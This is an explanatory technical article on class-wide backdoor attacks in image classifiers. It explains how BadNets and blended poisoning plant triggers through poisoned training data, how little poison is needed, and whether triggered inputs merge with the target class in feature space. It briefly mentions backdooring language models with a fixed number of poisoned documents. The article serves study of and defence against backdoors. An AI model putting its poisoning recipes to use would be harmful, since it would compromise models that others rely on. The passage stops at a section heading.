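# Class-wide backdoor attacks: how triggered inputs move into the target class's feature space, and how they are detected

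## What is a class-wide backdoor, and how do BadNets and blended poisoning plant one?

A backdoor attack plants a hidden rule in a machine-learning model, usually during training. The model handles ordinary inputs correctly, but when an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, the model gives an answer the attacker chose. In image classification, the trigger may be a small white square in the corner of a picture or a faint image laid over all of it, and the attacker's chosen answer is called the target class. A backdoor is class-wide if the trigger works on pictures of every class, so that a cat, a truck and a ship are all classified as "bird" when the trigger is added.

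The earliest papers on backdoors in deep neural networks date from 2017, and two attacks from that year are still the usual test cases. BadNets pastes a patch onto a picture, while blended poisoning mixes a pattern into it at low opacity. Both alter part of the training data and leave the model's ordinary accuracy roughly unchanged, so a buyer who tries the model on normal pictures is unlikely to notice anything. Researchers are less sure what the attacks do inside the network, which matters because many defenses look for poisoned data there.

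### How researchers measure an attack

A poisoned sample is a training example that the attacker has altered, usually by adding the trigger and changing the label to the target class. A triggered input is an image with the trigger that someone gives to the trained model. An attacker can hide a faint trigger in the training data and use a stronger one in inputs to the trained model.

The poison rate is the share of training samples that the attacker has poisoned. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, define one rate for the whole training set and another for a single class. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 50,000 training images in ten equal classes. If an attacker takes 500 images from the nine classes other than "bird", adds the trigger and relabels them "bird", 1% of the training set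 is poisoned, but the bird class now holds 5,500 images and about 9% of them carry the trigger. In CIFAR-100, which spreads the same number of images over a hundred classes, 500 poisoned samples would make up half of the target class. The target class can therefore have a high poison rate even when the rate for the whole set is low, which matters to any defender who examines the data class by class.

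Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test pictures that the model labels correctly. The attacker wants it to match the accuracy of an unpoisoned model. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Guo and colleagues exclude pictures that already belong to the target class, because if they were counted, a model that ignored the trigger would still score about 10% on ten equal classes by labelling those pictures correctly.

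### The two halves of a classifier

A deep classifier has two parts. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, write the whole as

y = softmax(L(R(x)))

where x is the picture and y the list of probabilities that comes out. R, the feature extractor, comprises every layer except the last. It turns the picture into a list of numbers, the embedding. L is the last layer, and it is linear: for each class it holds a weight vector w and a constant b, and it computes the score w·R(x) + b. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. In the digit classifier of the original BadNets experiments, the embedding has 512 numbers and the last layer turns them into ten scores.

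If the embedding had only two numbers, you could draw it as a point on a sheet of paper, and the sheet would be the feature space. Pictures of cats would form one cloud of points and pictures of trucks another. The class mean is the average of a class's points, the middle of its cloud. The covariance describes the cloud's shape, including how far the points spread around the mean in each direction and which directions vary together. Shape matters as much as position because, if the cat cloud is long and narrow, a point three units from the mean along its length is an ordinary cat, while a point three units off to the side resembles no cat in the training data.

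The points that represent a class in feature space rarely form a neat ellipse. Researchers commonly assume that a class's ordinary inputs lie on a thin, often curved sheet in the high-dimensional feature space, called the class manifold. In *TED++*, Le, Zhang and colleagues (2025) imagine a tube around this sheet and estimate the tube's thickness from a handful of clean examples.

The last layer divides the feature space with flat borders (straight lines, on the sheet of paper) and classifies every point on the bird side as a bird, whether it lies in the thick of the bird cloud or far out in empty space. A backdoor therefore works if triggered inputs land on the target side of the border, even if they are far from the real birds. An attack success rate of 100% doesn't show whether they land among the real birds, and much of the disagreement about class-wide backdoors is over that question.

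### Which pictures the trigger affects, and what the attacker controls

Many papers call a class-wide backdoor "source-agnostic". *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) contrasts it with a source-specific backdoor, whose trigger works only on images from classes the attacker selected, and notes that most defences assume the class-wide kind. In a face-recognition system, a source-specific trigger might make the system identify a dishonest administrator as the chief executive, but have no effect when anyone else wears it.

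A trigger works on more classes when the attacker poisons images from more classes. Tang and colleagues tested this on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes. They pasted a box-shaped trigger onto 200 images from each of several source classes, relabelled all of them to a single target class, and averaged the results over five runs. With one source class, which put the poison rate at 0.5% of the training set, 99.6% of triggered signs from that class were classified as the target. So were 54.6% of triggered signs from all classes taken together, though the network had seen the trigger on only one of them. With ten source classes, the figure for all classes rose to 95.8%. Using 2,000 images from one class, as many as in the ten-class run, raised it to only 67.1%. A backdoor can therefore be class-wide to different degrees. It tends to spread beyond the source classes by default,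 but an attacker who wants full coverage draws the poisoned samples from many classes.

BadNets and blended poisoning use one fixed pattern for every picture. An input-specific attack computes a new pattern for each picture, so a trigger copied from one picture does not work on another. Le and colleagues treat whether the trigger changes between pictures as separate from the choice of source classes, since some attacks combine a changing trigger with a restricted set of source classes.

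Attackers also differ in how much of the training they control. Guo and colleagues call it partial control when the attacker can only add data to someone else's training set, with or without the ability to set the labels. Under full control, the attacker trains the model and can also change the learning rate, the number of passes over the data or the loss that training minimises. The attacker's level of control also limits what a defender can do. A company that trains its own model can search the training set for poison. A customer who receives a finished model from an untrusted trainer has only the model, the inputs that arrive and any clean images the customer owns.

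### BadNets: a pasted patch

Training a large network takes a lot of computing power, so firms often hire an outside provider to do it, or download a finished model and adapt it. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) treats the provider as the attacker. The customer specifies the network's architecture, tests the result on private data and accepts it if the accuracy is high enough. Because the architecture is fixed, the attacker cannot add a second network to detect the trigger and override the first. The attacker must instead find weights that make a single network classify ordinary inputs accurately and also respond to the trigger.

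The attacker produces such weights by poisoning the training data. They copy a random subset of the training images, replace only a few pixels of each copy with the trigger, and give the copies false labels. They then add the copies to the training set and train the model as usual.

The simplest experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The trigger was either one bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner, where ordinary MNIST images are always dark. For each of the 90 ordered pairs of different digits, Gu and colleagues trained a network to read one digit as the other whenever the single bright pixel was present. An unpoisoned network read 99.5% of clean digits correctly, and the poisoned networks' error rates on clean digits were at most 0.17 percentage points higher. At least 99.91% of triggered digits got the false label. Another version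 of the attack made the network read every triggered digit as the next one up (a 3 as a 4, and so on) and worked on more than 99% of triggered images. The attack still succeeded when poisoned images made up 10% of the training set, which is at the top of the range that benchmarks now use. In some runs, the researchers had to adjust training settings such as the step size before training converged, which an attacker who only supplies data could not have done.

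None of these digit experiments is class-wide in the strict sense. In the 90 pairs, each network learned the trigger on one source digit, and success was measured on that digit. The shifting version covers all ten digits but has ten targets. The class-wide attack now called BadNets is a later simplification that puts a small white square on randomly chosen images from the whole set and relabels them all to one class. This is a small change, given how readily the trigger spread beyond its source class in the traffic-sign runs of Tang and colleagues, but the original experiments did not measure how well it works.

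Gu and colleagues then trained a standard object detector on 8,612 photographs of American traffic signs to find the signs and classify them as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs. The trigger was a yellow square or a picture of a bomb or flower, about the size of a Post-it note and placed at the bottom of the sign. The attacker wanted the detector to classify a stop sign with the trigger as a speed-limit sign.

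| Trigger | Triggered stop signs read as speed limit | Clean accuracy, average | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unpoisoned model) | – | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Yellow square | 90.3% | 89.3% | 82.9% |
| Bomb | 94.2% | 87.1% | 76.3% |
| Flower | 93.7% | 90.2% | 84.7% |

The averages would pass a casual inspection. The last column is less comfortable for the attacker: speed-limit signs, the target class, lost between four and twelve points of clean accuracy, and a customer who checked the results class by class might well have asked why. To see whether the attack worked outside the data set, the researchers stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network called it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. (They made sure that no cars were around, and took the note off again.)

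They also trained a version that gave triggered signs a random wrong label, which cut accuracy on those signs to 1.3%. They averaged the activity in this network's last convolutional layer, where visual feature extraction ends, and found three groups of neurons that responded only when the trigger was present.

Those neurons mattered in a final experiment on reuse, in which a user downloads the poisoned American model, keeps its convolutional layers, and trains the remaining layers from scratch on clean photographs of Swedish signs. The resulting model was 74.9% accurate on clean Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7% of a model built from an unpoisoned original. With the trigger present, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, against 70.2% for the unpoisoned model. When the researchers multiplied the input weights of the trigger neurons by 20 before releasing the American model, accuracy on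 triggered Swedish signs dropped to 45.1%, but accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3%. Even though the user had replaced the layers that assign labels, the trigger still reduced accuracy through the features alone. It no longer moved inputs toward one chosen class.

### Blended poisoning: a pattern at low opacity

In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) considered a much weaker attacker than the provider in the BadNets scenario. This attacker knows neither the network's architecture nor the rest of the training data, and can only add a few labelled pictures, as a dishonest employee on a data-collection team might. Their example was a face-recognition system that controls who may enter a building.

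Somebody may look through the training pictures, so the trigger ought to be hard to see. The blended attack therefore mixes it into the image:

x′ = (1 − α)x + αT

Here x is the original picture, T is a pattern of the same size, and α, between 0 and 1, is the pattern's opacity. At α = 0.2, each pixel is 80% of its original value plus 20% of the pattern's value. The attacker can use a small α for the poisoned samples, which other people may inspect, and a larger one for the triggered inputs, which perhaps only a camera will record.

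Chen and colleagues tried two patterns, a Hello Kitty cartoon and random noise, on a data set of about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. They trained a face-recognition network from scratch on the poisoned data, then tested the backdoor class-wide by blending the pattern into every face in the clean data set and counting how many the network classified as the target person. They counted a prediction only if the network gave it a probability above 0.85, as a security system might.

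With the noise pattern, 115 poisoned samples at α = 0.2 were enough to plant the backdoor. The network classified 97.4% of triggered faces as the target at α = 0.5, and its clean accuracy was 97.8%, the same as without poison. Success depended heavily on the trigger's strength at test time. The same network classified 53.7% of triggered faces as the target at α = 0.2 and 1.8% at α = 0.1. The cartoon pattern worked at a lower opacity. With α = 0.02 in training and 0.2 at test time, 115 poisoned samples gave 83% success and 577 gave 99.9%. A different pattern from the one in the training data never activated the backdoor.

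People often cite the figure of 115 poisoned samples to show how little poison a backdoor needs. That is about 0.02% of the data set's 600,000 images, but a much larger share of the target class. The data set has about 470 images per person on average, so for a typical target, roughly a fifth of the images labeled as that person would be poisoned.

Other variants used glasses as the trigger. With medium-sized purple sunglasses pasted onto the images, the attack needed 57 poisoned samples to succeed about 90% of the time. The researchers also photographed five friends wearing real glasses from five angles, and never tested on a person whose face appeared in the poisoned samples. With real sunglasses, two of the five passed as the target every time after 40 poisoned samples, but the attack remained unreliable for the other three even after 200.

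One defence tried in the same paper was an early distance test on the raw images. The researchers computed the average training image and discarded the 5% of images farthest from it. This removed no poisoned samples from either the blended glasses attack or an attack that uses a single face as its key.

In the other experiment, the defender took a face-recognition network already trained on clean data and trained only its last layer on the poisoned set. The cartoon pattern now needed 1,154 poisoned samples to reach 92.7%, while the noise pattern became easier to plant, reaching 99.9% with 11 samples. Because the rest of the network was frozen, training on the poisoned set cannot have moved the embeddings of triggered faces. The last layer must have learned a boundary that put those embeddings on the target's side. A class-wide backdoor can therefore be planted without moving triggered inputs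 into the target class's region of feature space.

### The attacks today

Both attacks still work on the networks that researchers now use for such tests. Le and colleagues ran them in October 2025 on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a common image network. BadNets succeeded 100.0% of the time and blended poisoning 99.9%. Clean accuracy was 92.5% and 93.6%, respectively, against 93.9% for a model trained without poisoned data. Clean accuracy can drop more on harder data. In their tests on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, BadNets succeeded 93.3% of the time and clean accuracy fell from 60.8% to 56.4%.

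In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on four data sets at two poison rates, again with ResNet-18. Clean accuracy never fell by more than one percentage point. The success rates were as follows, with the poison rate given as a share of the whole training set.

| Data set | BadNets, 5% | BadNets, 0.3% | Blended, 5% | Blended, 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
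| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 88.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 99.97% | 94.0% | 99.4% | 84.2% |
| Imagenette | 100% | 86.7% | 98.9% | 73.5% |

On CIFAR-10, 0.3% is 150 images. Imagenette has only about 9,500 training images, so the same rate gives fewer than 30, and both attacks are weaker there.

At these rates, models learn the patch more easily than the blend, but with almost no poison the order reverses. In an experiment in *TARE* (2026), ten poisoned images gave BadNets a success rate of 0.9%, barely above the 0.8% for a model never trained on the trigger. Ten blended images gave 13.4%, against 2.6% for an unexposed model. A poison rate that is harmless for one attack can therefore be enough for another. The blend is also harder to remove. *BackdoorBench* (2024), which tested twelve attacks against sixteen defences at poison rates from 0.1%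 to 10%, found that most defences remove BadNets easily, while blended poisoning survived most of them on all four data sets.

Papers use the word "blended" for more than one attack. Chen and colleagues blend a cartoon or noise pattern over the whole image. The benchmark in *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) uses the same white corner patch (3×3 pixels on CIFAR-10) for both BadNets and blended poisoning, but fades it to a weight of 0.2 for the blended version. A faded corner patch and a whole-image pattern may not affect a network's internals in the same way, which makes results from different papers harder to compare.

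### The claim that triggered inputs become indistinguishable

Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, classify attacks partly by how they affect a network's internal representations. One category is "class-wide" or "manifold-level" attacks, of which BadNets and blended poisoning are the standard examples. According to the survey, these attacks make the embeddings of triggered inputs collapse into the target class's distribution, which leaves them "indistinguishable from genuine target examples". Detectors that rely on clustering or distance therefore struggle to separate the two. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues also argue that the generality of class-wide attacks makes them easier to detect across many samples than attacks with a separate trigger for each image, given a sufficiently strong audit of the network's representations.

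The two statements are hard to reconcile if taken literally. If triggered inputs had exactly the same distribution of embeddings as real members of the target class, no test on those embeddings could do better than guessing. An audit can succeed only if some difference remains, either in the embeddings or in an earlier layer. "Indistinguishable" must therefore mean something weaker. It could mean that triggered inputs receive the same label with the same confidence, which the success rates make plausible. It could also mean that they lie no farther from the class mean than real members do, which would explain why distance fails to detect them, though they could still differ in direction.

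Choosing between these readings requires comparing triggered inputs with real members of the target class in feature space. The two founding papers counted labels instead. Gu and colleagues came closest to such a comparison when they found that some neurons responded only to the trigger, which does not fit the literal reading well. Tajalli and colleagues did compare embeddings, and they rate the traces both attacks leave in feature space as high.

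## Why does training carry triggered inputs toward the target class?

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, a number that is large when the network gives a picture's label a low probability. Poisoned samples go through the same process as any other picture. If a cat picture containing the trigger is labeled "bird", training changes the weights until the picture's embedding scores highest for "bird". Calculus gives the direction in which the embedding has to move, and shows that the loss depends little on whether the embedding ends up among those of real birds.

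### The push on one poisoned sample

The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the label. Let h be the embedding, w_k the last layer's weight vector for class k, p_k the probability of class k, and t the target class. Leaving out the constants b, which do not change the form of the result, the loss on a poisoned sample is

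L = −log p_t = −w_t·h + log Σ_k exp(w_k·h)

The derivative of the first term with respect to h is −w_t. The derivative of the second is Σ_k p_k w_k, because each exponential divided by the whole sum is that class's softmax probability. Training moves against the gradient, so the push on the embedding is

−∂L/∂h = w_t − Σ_k p_k w_k

For a triggered input labeled as the target class t, the negative gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the input's features is the target's weight vector, w_t, minus the average of all the classes' weight vectors, weighted by each class's current probability. *Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) splits this into a pull toward the target's weight vector, (1 − p_t)w_t, where p_t is the target's current probability, and a push away from the other weight vectors.

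Suppose the network already recognises cats and gives a triggered cat a 99% probability of being one. The average is then close to w_cat, so the push is close to w_bird − w_cat, which points equally toward "bird" and away from "cat". As training brings p_bird close to 1, the average approaches w_bird and the push shrinks to almost nothing. The formula doesn't include the position of the real birds, so once a poisoned cat is far enough over the border to be labelled "bird" with near certainty, the loss hardly moves it any further, wherever it is relative to them.

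Training also can't move an embedding directly. It can only change weights in the earlier layers, which process every other picture too. What the network learns from the poisoned pictures therefore depends on how the gradients from thousands of pictures combine.

### Why the trigger becomes the shortcut

In the earlier example of 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images from nine classes, about 55 are cats labelled "bird", while more than 4,900 clean cats keep the label "cat". The poisoned cats push a weight that responds to fur slightly toward "bird", but the clean cats push it much more strongly toward "cat". A weight that responds to the white square is pushed almost entirely by the 500 poisoned samples, all of which push it toward "bird".

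The pushes from different source classes agree only in part. A poisoned cat image contributes roughly w_bird − w_cat, and a poisoned truck image roughly w_bird − w_truck. If the weight vectors sum to zero, as they nearly do late in training on balanced data, the average push over all source classes points exactly along w_bird. The network can produce this shared part by responding to the trigger alone. Removing cat features from cats and truck features from trucks would also require a response to the source class, because that part of the push differs from class to class.

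Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, observed the shortcut forming during training. They gave a CIFAR-10 network a second, two-layer branch that ran straight from the picture to the classifier, and averaged the two branches' predictions. Early in training, the short branch had a higher attack success rate than the main branch and a lower clean accuracy. The gradients at the two branches' outputs were equal in size before training. Within six epochs (passes over the data), the short branch's gradient on poisoned samples was more than 20 times the main branch's for BadNets, and more than 1,000 times for two attacks that leave the labels unchanged. On clean samples, the ratio stayed at about 1. Zhu and colleagues explain that the trigger's gradients add up across a batch of pictures, while the gradients from varied clean content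 partly cancel.

The size of those ratios depends partly on the experiment's design. The short branch contains an attention module meant to detect trigger patterns, and Zhu and colleagues note that the main branch also learns the backdoor if nothing prevents it. The experiment is better evidence of what a network learns first than of where it finally stores the backdoor.

The full results of Tang and colleagues' traffic-sign experiment show how far the shortcut extends beyond the classes it was learned from. Each percentage below is the share of triggered signs, from all classes, that the network assigned to the target class.

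| Poisoned images | All from one source class | 200 from each of several source classes |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (0.5% of the data) | 54.6% | – |
| 400 | 56.7% | 69.6% (two classes) |
| 600 | 59.9% | 74.9% (three classes) |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 83.1% (five classes) |
| 2,000 | 67.1% | 95.8% (ten classes) |

When all the poisoned images show one kind of sign, the rule "trigger plus this kind of sign" fits the training data as well as "trigger" alone. Poisoned images from other classes are needed to rule out the narrower rule, because more images of the same sign fit both.

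Tang and colleagues also pasted the trigger onto random images that belonged to none of the classes. Even the network with 200 poisoned images from a single class assigned 98.7% of these to the target class, and they concluded that the trigger leads to the target label independently of the object in the picture. The same network assigned only 54.6% of triggered real signs to the target. The trigger was identical in both tests, so the difference must come from the signs, whose features still counted toward their own classes and outweighed the trigger in almost half of the cases.

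### Three classes on a sheet of paper

A small example shows how this competition affects the position of a triggered input. Suppose the embedding has two dimensions and there are three classes, bird (the target), cat and truck. Their weight vectors have length 1 and stand 120° apart, so the dot product of any two is −1/2. Each class mean lies 6 units from the origin in the direction of its weight vector, so any two means are 10.4 apart.

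A clean cat input whose features are at the class mean scores 6 for "cat" and −3 for "bird". If the trigger adds a vector of length a along w_bird, the features move to 6w_cat + a·w_bird. The bird score rises to a − 3 and the cat score falls to 6 − a/2. The margin of "bird" over "cat" is therefore 1.5a − 9, so the label flips to "bird" once a exceeds 6.

| Input | Margin of "bird" over "cat" | Distance from the bird mean |
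|---|---|---|
| Clean cat | −9 | 10.4 |
| Triggered cat, a = 6 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Triggered cat, a = 9 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Triggered cat, a = 12 | 9 | 6.0 |
| Triggered cat, a = 18 | 18 | 10.4 |
| Clean bird | 9 | 0 |

A triggered input can get the same label as a clean input, with nearly the same confidence, while lying elsewhere in feature space. At a = 12, the triggered cat has the same margin over "cat" as a clean bird. The model gives it a slightly higher probability of being a bird, 99.99% against 99.98%, because it also scores lower for "truck". But it lies at a distance of 6 from the bird mean. No value of a brings it closer than 5.2, and a stronger trigger eventually moves it past the birds.

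To land on the bird mean, the triggered cat would have to lose its cat features as well as gain bird features, a shift of 6w_bird − 6w_cat. A triggered truck would need a different shift, because it would have to lose truck features instead. Adding a single vector moves cats and trucks by the same amount, so the two groups stay 10.4 apart however strong the trigger is. This limit need not apply to real networks, because their layers aren't linear. Many use a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so a trigger signal strong enough to drive the cat and truck units below zero would erase both kinds of feature.

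Points can also differ in far more ways in a real embedding than on a sheet of paper. If the embedding has 512 numbers and there are ten classes, a point can move in at least 502 independent directions without changing any of its ten scores. The loss on a poisoned sample does not push the point along any of those directions.

*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) gives two informal reasons why poisoned samples should stay apart from clean samples with the same label in feature space. First, the trigger's signal has to be strong enough to overwhelm the image's real content, and only poisoned samples have that signal. Second, the rule "this patch means bird" doesn't depend on what birds look like, so a network can learn it without building bird features for a triggered cat. The example only partly supports the first reason. The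 signal does have to be strong, but a network that also suppressed the source features could still put poisoned samples and birds in the same part of feature space.

### Adding and subtracting the trigger in real networks

The example assumes that a trigger adds roughly the same vector to every input. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, tested this on 33 poisoned vision transformers, networks that cut a picture into patches and keep a vector for each. They ran clean pictures and triggered copies through each network and averaged the difference between their activations at one layer. Adding this average to the activations of clean pictures sent 93.7% of them to the target class. When they removed the direction of this average from the networks' weights, the attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, and accuracy on clean pictures dropped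 by less than one percentage point. Only one backdoor, a blended attack on CIFAR-100, still worked after the removal.

Subtracting the trigger's displacement reveals more about the source features. In *Kill it with FIRE*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) used 100 pairs of images to estimate the average displacement at five depths in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 or traffic signs. They then subtracted it from the features of triggered inputs and ran the remaining layers on the result. At the best depth for each attack, accuracy on the true labels came within one percentage point of clean accuracy in more than half of the combinations of attack, data set and network. In the worst combination, it was 84.1%, compared with a clean accuracy of 97.5%.

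These results rule out a complete merger at those depths, but not a later one. If triggered cats and triggered trucks had identical activations there, subtracting one vector from both would leave them identical, and the later layers would give both the same label. The best depth varied with the attack. For one that warps the image, it was the third of five, several layers before the final embedding.

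### Neural collapse and the case for a merger

The best theoretical reason to expect triggered inputs to merge with the target class comes from the end of training. The push from the loss never quite reaches zero, and practitioners often continue training long after the network labels every training picture correctly. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, examined this phase in three families of network on seven image data sets. They found a pattern that they named neural collapse:

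- The embeddings of each class contract toward their class mean.
- Measured from their common centre, the class means approach equal lengths and equal angles, as far apart as possible.
- The last layer's weight vectors line up with the class means.
- The network's label becomes that of the nearest class mean.

With three classes, the limiting arrangement is the one in the example above, with 120° between classes. With ten, the angle is about 96°.

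Training treats a poisoned sample the same way as any other picture with its label. Yang and colleagues analysed a simplified model in which training can place every embedding freely, up to a maximum length, while the weight vectors stay fixed in the symmetric arrangement. In this model, the loss is lowest when all embeddings with the same label sit at a single point along their weight vector, even if the classes differ in size. This result depends on the length limit. In the example, the triggered cat at a = 12 has an embedding of length 10.4. If embeddings could be no longer than 6, the lowest loss for a sample labelled "bird" would be at the bird mean. A real network can't place its embeddings freely, but training usually penalises large weights, which discourages long embeddings in a similar way.

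Full collapse would therefore put poisoned training samples exactly where the real birds are. In practice, the degree of collapse varies, and backdoors can weaken it. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (Gu, Javidi and colleagues, 2024) compared clean and poisoned networks after long training. Its clearest results are for the German traffic signs. In the table, lower numbers mean stronger collapse, and the last column gives the share of training images for which the label of the nearest class mean differs from the network's predicted label.

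| Share of training set poisoned | Spread within classes, relative to spread between them | Nearest mean disagrees with network |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.16 | 0% |
| 5% | 1.35 | 1.7% |
| 10% | 2.25 | 6.9% |
| 20% | 5.06 | 16.8% |

On CIFAR-10, by contrast, Gu, Javidi and colleagues saw no significant difference in either measure. On CIFAR-100, they describe the contraction of classes as significantly weaker under poisoning, but their numbers barely change: 0.892 without poison, 0.917 at a 1% poison rate and 0.883 at 5%. They found a more consistent effect in the last layer, which lost symmetry on all three data sets. They traced the cause on CIFAR-10, where the target class had a shorter weight vector and a shorter class mean than the other classes.

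Poisoned samples lying away from the real signs may not have caused the disruption. The disagreement rate in the last column is an average over 43 classes, and all the poisoned samples belong to one of them, so they can contribute at most 2.3 percentage points. At a poison rate of 10% or more, most of the disagreement must come from clean signs in other classes. Class imbalance may also have contributed, since it can disturb neural collapse without any trigger, and a 20% poison rate adds nearly 8,000 images to the target class in a data set that averages about 900 per class. Wrong labels may contribute too. *Memorization-Dilation* (Nguyen, Levie and Lienen, 2022) connects weaker collapse with the memorisation of mislabelled samples. Poisoned samples are mislabelled, though the network doesn't need to memorise them one by one because they share a trigger.

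Gu, Javidi and colleagues also fixed the last layer in the symmetric arrangement before training on poisoned CIFAR-10 images. They read the result as support for a conflict between backdoors and neural collapse, but the attack still succeeded 90.7% of the time, compared with 95.1% in an ordinary run. Because the last layer could not adapt to the poison, the feature extractor must have learned the backdoor. In Chen and colleagues' frozen-network experiment, only the last layer learned it. Either half of a classifier can therefore carry a backdoor by itself, and ordinary training can change both. Triggered inputs may then move only part of the way toward the target class, as in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026), where triggered CIFAR-10 images shift toward the target's mean at a 1% poison rate.

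### How strong the trigger has to be

None of this explains why so little poison is enough. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, answer that question for a model simple enough to solve exactly. The clean data form two equal Gaussian clouds with means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ. The attacker takes a fraction π of the class at μ, adds a trigger of strength α in direction v, and gives these samples the other label. (As a share of the whole training set, the poison rate is π/2.) The classifier is a single neuron,

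f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

and the sign of f decides the label. The squared term responds to large values in the direction u, and β sets its strength. Seddik and Seddik fit w, β and c by least squares, as if the training data were unlimited. They compare a linear model, in which β is zero, with a feature-learning model, in which u points in the direction that best detects the trigger. The linear model stands in for networks whose internal features hardly change during training. The main results assume a trigger that is unrelated to the difference between the classes, so that a clean model would ignore it.

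In the linear model, the poison tilts w against the trigger direction by an amount proportional to πα. A triggered input lies α further along that direction, so the trigger's total effect on the score is proportional to πα². In the feature-learning model, β is zero without poison and proportional to πα² with it. The neuron multiplies β by the square of the trigger signal, which is itself proportional to α², so the effect grows as πα⁴. To hold the success rate constant as the poison becomes rarer, the attacker needs

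α ∝ π^(−1/2) in the linear model, and α ∝ π^(−1/4) with feature learning.

If the attacker cuts the poison by a factor of 100, the trigger must therefore be ten times as strong in the linear model and 3.2 times as strong in the feature-learning one. Suppose clean accuracy is 93% and the attacker wants to succeed 90% of the time. With π at 1%, the formulas give a trigger strength of about 25 for the linear model and 6 for the feature-learning one, in units of the data's spread. With π at 0.01%, they give about 251 and 19. Clean accuracy hardly changes in either model, because the drop is of order π².

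The attack success rate stays below 100% in both models. At 93% clean accuracy, it can reach at most about 98.5% when poisoned examples are rare, no matter how strong the trigger is. The clean data keep w pointing along the difference between the classes, so a triggered input's original features still count toward its original class. As in the three-class example, the trigger outweighs these features without removing them, and random variation leaves a few triggered inputs outside the target class.

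The theory covers one neuron, two classes and one source class, so it doesn't explain how a trigger spreads across classes or where embeddings land in a deep network. Seddik and Seddik also set the direction u by hand. When they trained it with the other parameters, its overlap with the trigger was between 0.6 and 0.95 of the maximum. They tested the two laws on points drawn from Gaussian clouds fitted to image data sets, so the close match is less surprising than it would be on the images themselves. In a separate experiment with a neural network trained on synthetic data and three image data sets, a weaker trigger was enough at every poison rate when the network's features could change.

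They present their result as a mechanism for the finding that a nearly constant number of poisoned documents can backdoor language models of very different sizes. The result only partly explains this finding. If the number of poisoned samples stays fixed while the data set grows a hundredfold, π falls a hundredfold, and by the formula the trigger must still be about three times as strong.

In this theory the trigger is equally strong in training and in use, and strengthening it always helps the attacker. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) vary the trigger's strength in training while holding its strength in use fixed. For a linear classifier with squared loss, they prove that as the training strength α increases, the weight along the trigger direction rises to a peak and then declines, following a curve of the form Aα/(B + Cα²). With the logistic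 loss, a two-class version of cross-entropy, the cause is the shrinking gradient described at the start of this section. A very strong trigger makes poisoned samples so easy to classify that they stop producing a gradient, and the network never learns to respond to a weaker version. They found the same peak when they trained a ResNet-18 on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% of the training set poisoned. Clean accuracy rose with the strength of the training trigger.

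Flynn and colleagues find that a trigger of fixed strength works best in the direction where the clean data vary least. Seddik and Seddik's formula implies the same, since the required strength is proportional to 1/√(v·Σ⁻¹v), which is smallest where the variance is smallest. Their text, however, says that high-variance directions require less strength. The corner pixel that BadNets used on handwritten digits is an extreme case of a low-variance direction, since clean images don't vary there at all.

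## Do triggered inputs land inside the target class or beside it?

A backdoor works as soon as triggered inputs cross into the target class's region of feature space. Training can move them further in, but measurements of how far differ between networks. In one CIFAR-10 network, triggered inputs lie among the target class's own images, while in several others they form a separate group beside them. In neither case do the two sets merge completely, so "indistinguishable" overstates their overlap.

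### Three meanings of "collapse"

Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues wrote that triggered embeddings collapse into the target class's distribution. "Collapse" could describe any of these situations:

- Same label: the network assigns triggered inputs to the target class. Attack success rate measures this and nothing more.
- Same region: triggered inputs lie about as close to the target's class mean as its clean images do.
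- Same distribution: every part of feature space holds the same share of the triggered inputs as of the target's clean images.

Detection from the embeddings is impossible only if the embeddings of triggered inputs and clean target images have the same distribution. A detector that flags every embedding in some region A catches a share P(A) of the triggered inputs and wrongly flags a share Q(A) of the clean target images. The largest value of P(A) − Q(A) over all regions is the total variation distance between the two distributions. If it is zero, every detector flags both kinds of image equally often. Otherwise, some detector beats guessing, though a defender may not have the data to find it.

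Triggered inputs can lie within the target class's region and still be distributed very differently from the class. For example, the birds might form a wide cloud on the sheet of paper, with all the triggered cats in a coin-sized spot near the cloud's middle that contains only 5% of the birds. The cats would be closer to the bird mean than most birds are, but a detector that flagged everything in that spot would catch every triggered cat and wrongly flag only 5% of the birds.

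Both of the stronger meanings require genuine examples of the target class for comparison, and some tasks don't have a target class. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025) studied speech models, including one that estimates a speaker's age. The attacker's target was the number 25, so the researchers had to build a substitute class from all speakers aged 18 to 32.

### A network in which triggered inputs land inside

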